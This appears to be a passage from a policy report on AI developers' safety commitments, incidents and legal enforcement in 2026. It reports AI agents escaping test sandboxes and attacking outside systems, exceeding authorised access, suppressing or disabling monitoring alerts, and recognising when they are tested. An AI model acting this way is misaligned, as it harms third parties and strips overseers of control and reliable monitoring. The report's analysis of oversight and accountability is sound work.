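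OpenAI paused some training, started to rewrite its framework, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The new safeguards were probably not enough at first. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

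OpenAI gave up much more by shelving a nearly finished model than by changing an exit agreement, so this is the strongest reform of its conduct in any of these cases. Embarrassment can explain only part of the decision, because a model that ignores its limits might attack somebody else, and customers would be unlikely to want it.

One apparent reform had started too early to be a response. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August. It began the day after OpenAI identified its agents, so the three organisations had almost certainly arranged it beforehand. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked. They gave OpenAI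 a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not free to say if it had.

### Anthropic's disclosures and delays

Two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic seems to have revealed this before any reporter did, but a rival's similar failure had just become public, so the disclosure was not entirely spontaneous. Anthropic asked METR to investigate, and at the end of August it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

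Anthropic wrote in a letter to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfigured tests rather than as evidence that its models had the wrong goals, but it later backed away from this explanation. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode included the letter in a list of complaints, along with version 3.0 and Anthropic's spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and Amodei's answer. Amodei cited decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including its support for California's SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biological questions and its delay of a model called Mythos. He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Settled cynics would do so every time, so a list of good deeds rarely persuades them.

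On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model, the first and longest stage of building it, from November to January. This was closer to what the old policy had promised. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that he might extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

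News reports disagree about what Anthropic stopped. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) wrote for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas Mathur and HuffPost Greece describe a delay to training. The difference matters because a company that pauses releases gives up revenue immediately, while it can delay training and keep selling the models it has already trained.

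Either way, Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so. This complicates the view that dropping a commitment shows what a company will do. It also complicates Kaplan's argument, because Anthropic slowed down alone, at least for a while, in an industry where Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares were up 8%, so investors did not seem to mind much, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

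Six weeks may not be the long and costly pause that Mowshowitz had in mind. Anthropic also chose the date, the length and the conditions for restarting, whereas under the old policy a threshold and missing safeguards would have decided them, at least on paper. Some critics also want the company to stop for longer. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the Future of Life Institute was condemning it for racing towards AI that can build itself.

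### Evaluators inside the companies

The summer's incidents strengthened the case for letting outsiders look at more than finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company supervises a model, and some models can tell when somebody is testing them. Apollo evaluates models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

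In an essay dated 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access like an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a weaker promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that nobody with other significant business at a developer should do this job. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding and access were still unsettled.

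Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), comes much closer to the pledge. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But METR is the only evaluator at this level. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

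OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the terms do not give them the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI judged itself by the weaker of its two promises. He hopes the first phase will lead to more. It is too early to call the shortfall a breach, because the pledge was less than three months old at the start of December.

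METR can now compare OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. It had more freedom to publish at Anthropic in October than in the summer pilot at OpenAI. But both companies can still end these arrangements, which gives an evaluator who wants to be invited back some reason to be tactful.

### Comparing the cases

Outsiders know about these cases because a reporter, a watchdog, a victim or the company itself revealed them. Nobody can count the gaps that companies fixed quietly or the ones that are still hidden, so the share of known cases that ended in reform is weak evidence of how often exposure works.

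Developers made their biggest changes after incidents in which their models broke into other people's systems. Such an incident would demand a response even if the company had promised nothing, because victims may sue, regulators get involved, and the company learns that its next model could do worse. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has opened an inquiry into the industry. Where the only complaint was a broken or bent promise, as with Deep Think and the 20% of computing power, the developers mostly explained themselves and carried on. Harm to third parties, more than embarrassment over a broken promise, may therefore explain the strongest responses. The main exception is OpenAI's exit agreements, though there too the company had threatened identifiable people with a loss.

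The table codes each case as it stood at the start of December 2026. Several codes are disputed, especially where a developer denies that its promise applied.

| Case | Kind of gap | Who exposed it | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Conduct at odds with general ideals; no specific commitment | Press and former staff | Conduct reform | Apparently |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Alleged breach; reinterpretation | Former staff and press | Gap persists or is uncheckable | Pledge runs to July 2027 |
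| xAI's framework | Breach of a deadline | Watchdogs | Late compliance | Yes, with later revisions |
| xAI's 50% limit on lying | Breach, which xAI disputes | xAI's own model card; watchdog | One model passed narrowly, then retraction | No |
| Google's Deep Think | Alleged breach; reinterpretation | Watchdog | No known change | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's testing lapses, 2024 | Minor breaches | Anthropic | Better tracking, with partial retraction | Replaced by version 3.0 |
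| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Weakening revision | Anthropic | Retraction, with new reporting duties | Yes; a voluntary delay followed |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Failed safeguards; breach unclear | Victim, then OpenAI and evaluators | Conduct reform | Partly; another incident in September |
| Anthropic's models outside their tests | Failed safeguards; breach unclear | Anthropic | Temporary pauses and outside investigation | Too early to tell |
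| Anthropic's evaluator pledge | Little gap, apart from Accenture's business ties | Evaluators' open letter | Largely carried out with METR | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge | Alleged shortfall in access | Mowshowitz | Partly carried out | Too early to tell |

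## When the law takes up developers' own promises

An AI developer makes its safety commitments to the public, so usually no one has a contract to sue under if it breaks them. The law can still make a promise enforceable in two ways. A legislature can require the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so that ignoring the framework is itself illegal. Or a public authority can treat the promise as a statement to the public and sue the developer for misleading people.

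Suppose a developer promises that a person will watch every test of its AI agents, then runs tests with nobody watching. Under the first approach, the authority must show that the promise is part of the developer's framework and that the developer broke it. Under the second, the promise could come from a blog post or an interview, but the authority must show that it was likely to deceive people. A vague promise is hard to enforce under either approach.

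### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

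The framework has to cover ten topics. They include how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or name a test a model must pass.

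SB 53 separately prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Enforcement also depends on the attorney general's willingness to sue companies in an industry that is very important to the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, AI companies attracted $366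 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It could therefore drop a numerical limit, as xAI did, without violating the law. In the illustrative calculation in the section on theories, SB 53 raises the penalty for breaking a promise secretly but adds almost no penalty for withdrawing it.

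Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that repeatedly lost control of its agents could therefore plausibly argue that it didn't have to report any of it.

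New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. The legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left it out.

The European Union goes further. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice also agree to write and implement a framework, but the underlying AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they have promised to. A company cannot remove that duty by editing its framework. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion,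 the maximum would be $600 million.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law. The dispute is over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which called for safeguards against misalignment when the company used a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. OpenAI maintained that this requirement applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods, and told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

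OpenAI's defence may work better against SB 53's rules on what developers say than against its requirement that they follow their frameworks. If OpenAI said that it was following its framework, the good-faith exception would protect that statement as long as the company honestly and reasonably read the entry that way. But the exception covers only statements, so a court asked whether OpenAI had actually complied would still have to decide what the framework required. No court has yet ruled on how to read an ambiguous framework. If courts resolve ambiguity in the company's favour, developers will have a good reason to write unclear frameworks.

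In September 2026 the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, this time over its releases of Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. Judging whether Astra's safeguards were adequate requires internal test results and details of the company's security, whereas the Codex dispute concerns an entry anyone can read.

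By the start of December, neither accusation had led to a public finding that OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 lets a watchdog make a stronger complaint by alleging a violation of state law instead of a broken promise. But it is not yet clear what happens to a company found to have violated the law.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public. The table compares assurances that the state attributes to OpenAI with the conduct it alleges. The last row comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

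| OpenAI's assurance, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It tests models in sandboxes, research environments secure enough to stop them causing damage outside | Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| It monitors its models robustly and keeps experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
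| It applies appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately leaves out or removes, during training and experiments, protections that its released models have |
| Its Preparedness Framework calls for continuous, robust monitoring | It did not put that monitoring in place |

The allegations about monitoring look the most promising for the state. A company either maintains "constant oversight" or it doesn't. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an NPR report, says OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But the state will still have to compare the exact words of each assurance with what OpenAI was doing when it gave it.

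An escape from a sandbox is weaker evidence of deception, because a company can describe its security accurately and still suffer a failure nobody expected. California argues that this failure was foreseeable, since OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the testing environment was flawed. The allegation about missing protections is weaker still, because testers often have to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do. OpenAI could also argue that "appropriate" safeguards for a test differ from those for a product.

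The state also relies on OpenAI's later disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures support the state's argument that the danger continues and a judge should step in, though they don't prove that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false when it made them.

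### Two claims and a list of remedies

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove intent to deceive. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claim covers misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. For example, the state says OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

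The second claim is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim depends much less on what OpenAI promised, so the state might win it even if a court found every assurance accurate. But what a company tells the public can still matter to a nuisance claim. In an earlier case, California courts held lead paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

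The complaint's first page does not list SB 53. The law could still matter to the first claim, because a violation of another statute can count as an unlawful practice. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state ask for an order changing how OpenAI works, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. The state is seeking that order, along with an order to end the alleged nuisance, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

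California also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on how a court counts violations. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those incidents each counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted far more violations when a company misled the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

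Bonta has called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents are losses of control reported by OpenAI, and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The count might include an agent that left its test environment and did nothing harmful.

### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had worked extensively and transparently on it since the attack, including through independent reports, stronger safeguards and a way to detect when agents depart from their instructions. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

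KPBS notes that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, have reported similar trouble, with their AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. This helps OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does little to answer the charge of deception, because a company can mislead people about a problem its rivals share.

California disputes the claim that OpenAI cooperated. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. If that is true, OpenAI's 2024 reform of its exit agreements helped current staff less than it seemed to.

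No court had ruled on any of these allegations when IBTimes UK reported the filing. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, the latest development in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the newsletter is not part of the court proceedings.

Other states are using similar laws. *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* announces Florida's suit, which accuses the company of falsely assuring users that its product was safe. The Associated Press counts at least eight states suing over alleged harm from ChatGPT. A coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for more information after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*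 calls California's case the first filed by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that attack cannot have been the original reason for it. An inquiry only gathers information, and the FTC has not announced any finding.

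The FTC has long enforced companies' own promises. For years most American companies had no general legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but if a company published one and ignored it, the FTC could call the policy deceptive. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties when a company violates an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated its order.

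If AI developers followed the same path, a first case would turn a published promise into a binding order, and only a later violation would be very expensive. Facebook took eight years to reach that stage. A new generation of AI models arrives every few months, so an order about today's testing methods might be out of date before anyone enforced it.

### An agreement with a deadline

California's attorney general already had a binding agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a for-profit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Bonta allowed this after OpenAI accepted several conditions. One required it to appoint, by a fixed date, another director who would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. Such a director should find it easier to put the foundation's mission before the company's profits. OpenAI made the appointment before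 the deadline.

This is the clearest case so far of OpenAI doing what an enforceable promise required. But the promise was unusually easy to keep and to check. It specified one action and a date, anybody could compare the two boards, and the appointment delayed no product. An official with power over the company was also waiting for the appointment. So the case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a legal duty that required it to give up a profitable release.

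Another condition was harder to judge. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a *Politico* report, says the agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face nine months later. It is much easier for an agreement to require a committee than to ensure that it works. The committee may have reviewed the models and missed the danger, or it may never have looked at models that OpenAI was still testing.

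Before the attack, critics had wanted stronger terms. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a May press release, reports that a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged Bonta to revisit the deal. Citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, they argued that the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission. Six months later Bonta sued OpenAI under general consumer and nuisance law.

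### Learning to promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking its promises, its lawyers will want it to promise less. AI developers' commitments might come to resemble privacy policies. Many of these are long and reserve such broad rights to use people's data that a company can't easily violate them. Nike responded to Kasky's lawsuit in a similar way, by temporarily going silent.

SB 53 requires a large developer to address all ten topics in its framework, but the commitments can be weak. A framework can cover the decision to release a model by stating that the company will do so when it judges the risks acceptable, a commitment that would be almost impossible to breach. If the framework sets a numerical threshold instead, the attorney general has something to enforce.

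Disclosing incidents also carries a legal risk. Mint, citing Reuters, reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, California's complaint drew on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. A rival that had kept quiet about similar incidents would have given the state less to use. But California is also suing because it thinks OpenAI disclosed too little, and its investigators might have found some of the incidents anyway.

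There is little evidence yet that the new laws have weakened developers' promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but attributed the change to competition and unclear tests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to a rival, months before California enacted SB 53. xAI's removal of its limit on lying is a more plausible example, because the new framework borrowed from the European code, but xAI had already embarrassed itself with that limit.

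### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic dealt with this problem by separating the promises required by law from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that sabotage its work or escape its control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law.

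The argument against having separate voluntary and legally binding safety policies is that a company can win admiration for the voluntary one while answering in court only for the other. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 53 probably did not oblige it to follow. Few customers or journalists are likely to know which of two similar-sounding policies is legally binding.

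The case for a voluntary policy is that a company needs somewhere to publish aims it may not meet. If every ambitious statement could lead to a penalty, Anthropic would probably stop publishing them, and its staff and critics could no longer quote them back to the company. The voluntary policy is also not entirely outside the law, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. Anthropic could violate that ban by claiming to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy when it did not.

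The split between a compliance framework and a voluntary policy seems defensible if the developer states prominently in each document whether it is binding and what the other leaves out. It would look much worse if the framework shrank over time while the more impressive promises stayed in the voluntary policy.

### Should the law prescribe safeguards?

Legislators could write the safeguards themselves instead of relying on companies' promises. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argues against doing so at this stage. Researchers still disagree about which tests predict danger, and a legislature that put one of them into law could force developers to keep running it after they had found a better one. In 2024 Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagreed about much else, argued in *TIME* that developers should have to disclose more about their models' capabilities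 and risks, and that whistleblowers should be protected. Such laws let governments learn how the industry works before they decide what to require.

Ball's argument is strongest for technical tests, which can go out of date within months. It is weaker for duties such as keeping records of what agents do or reporting every serious escape, because these would be useful whatever test a developer ran. Bromley and Powell's work on companies that follow policies which don't achieve their purpose partly supports him, since companies could comply with a detailed legal checklist without becoming much safer. But a law that enforces only the promises companies choose to make can't help when those promises are poorly chosen.

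Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks can also lead to firmer rules, if legislators use what they learn. That has not happened yet at the federal level. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that Congress has not yet passed a pending comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty, so the only direct consequence of ignoring it is embarrassment, as with the White House commitments of 2023.

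A signed commitment might still matter in court. If a signatory told the public that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could treat that as deception, as it could any other false statement. A company that signed and said nothing more would be safer, because the agency or state would have to argue about what its signature led people to believe.

The accord could also reduce demand for binding rules by making the problem seem under control, as Brunsson's theory predicts. But California was not satisfied and sued one of the signatories seven weeks later.

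## The public and AI staff: disillusion, departure or demands for rules

Attorneys general and members of Congress answer to voters, so AI developers are more likely to face outside rules if the public distrusts them and wants the government to act. American pollsters have found plenty of distrust and strong support for rules, but it is much less clear that broken safety commitments are the reason.

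### Confidence in the companies

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, Pew Research Center asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 59% had not too much or none, the same share as when Pew asked in August 2024. Between the two surveys, critics accused xAI of breaking its safety commitments and Google and OpenAI of bending theirs. Few people outside the field heard about these disputes, which may be why confidence didn't change. The second survey ended the day before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

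The share of respondents with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

Gallup asks a broader question every year, about how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted them a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. But "businesses" includes all those that use AI, not only those that develop it, and over the same year the share of these young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. People who fear losing their jobs to AI have reason to distrust employers who use it, whether or not AI developers follow their safety frameworks.

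Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found slightly less distrust of AI companies than of large technology companies. Net trust, the share who trust an institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't, was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and lower still for the federal government. If broken safety commitments were driving distrust, one might expect AI companies to rank below large technology companies. The comparison is loose, however, because Google and Meta belong in both categories.

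### Before and after the attack on Hugging Face

Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after the summer's incidents. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March, and 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In its September poll, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figure was 53%. The large rise came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and opinion barely changed afterwards.

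In September, 74% also said they had not so much trust in the leaders of AI companies or none at all. Quinnipiac did not report this figure in March, so these polls cannot show whether trust had fallen since then.

In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about the same size, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points. August was also too late for a baseline, because OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack in July.

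The table shows the questions that pollsters repeated.

| Pollster | View measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
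| Gallup | A lot of or some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

None of these questions mentions a broken safety commitment, and no major pollster appears to have asked about one. The answers could all come from general distrust of technology companies, or from the developers' own warnings, since 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

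### Support for outside rules

Most Americans want someone other than the AI companies to set the rules, whatever the source of their distrust. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A Utah science teacher interviewed for the article was frustrated mainly with President Trump for letting the companies "do whatever they want".

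Self-regulation has a few supporters. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that ranks companies on how well they meet public expectations, asked 1,000 adults on 18 August who should oversee AI. Eighteen percent chose a coalition of companies, and 11% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. Among people who use AI daily, the figures were 29% and 18%. Using the products may have reassured them, or people who already trusted the industry may be more likely to use AI daily.

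Someone who distrusts developers but wants a law resembles the angry campaigner more than the cynic. But supporting a law in a survey takes little effort, and a cynic might do so while expecting the companies to get around it. Pew's finding about the government also suggests that many people want it to write rules but don't expect the rules to be good.

### What users did

People who distrust AI companies have mostly kept using their products. ChatGPT's reported number of weekly users worldwide rose from over 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. American surveys show a similar pattern. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, the share who had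 used AI for research was up 14 points from a year earlier, even though the share expecting more harm than good was up 11 points.

People can distrust an AI developer and still use its products without being inconsistent. A student can think OpenAI is untrustworthy and still want help with an essay, and an employee may have to use whatever her company has bought. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people trust a developer. But it does mean that developers have lost few customers to distrust, which reduces the penalty for breaking a promise.

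Users reacted strongly once, in a dispute over military work. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused terms the Pentagon wanted, and that OpenAI replaced it at the end of February 2026 on a contract worth up to $200 million. Some ChatGPT users called for a boycott. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026) estimated that almost four times as many Americans uninstalled the app on 28 February as on the day before. Over the following days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month, and on 2 March more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

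Altman responded within days. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the deal. He said the company would amend the contract and that the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. The boycott may have contributed to his response, though OpenAI was also facing criticism from the press and probably from its own staff.

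The boycott was not a reaction to a breached safety commitment, and percentages without totals don't show how many people left. Deleting an app is also easy to do and to reverse, and ChatGPT's later growth suggests that the losses were small or brief. The users who moved to Claude evidently believed that one developer had better principles than another, so they were not cynical about the whole industry. Yet Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause only four days before the uninstalls jumped. Either the new users hadn't heard about that, or they cared more about military use.

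### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of AI companies had joined the military dispute before OpenAI signed its contract. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter that called for limits on military AI and accused the government of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The employees wanted their companies to insist on those limits together.

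A much larger group appealed to the US government instead. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately or mention any broken commitment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

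*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day of its launch, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The estimate takes employee numbers from LinkedIn, but even if it is off by half, the great majority did not sign. They may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the letter.

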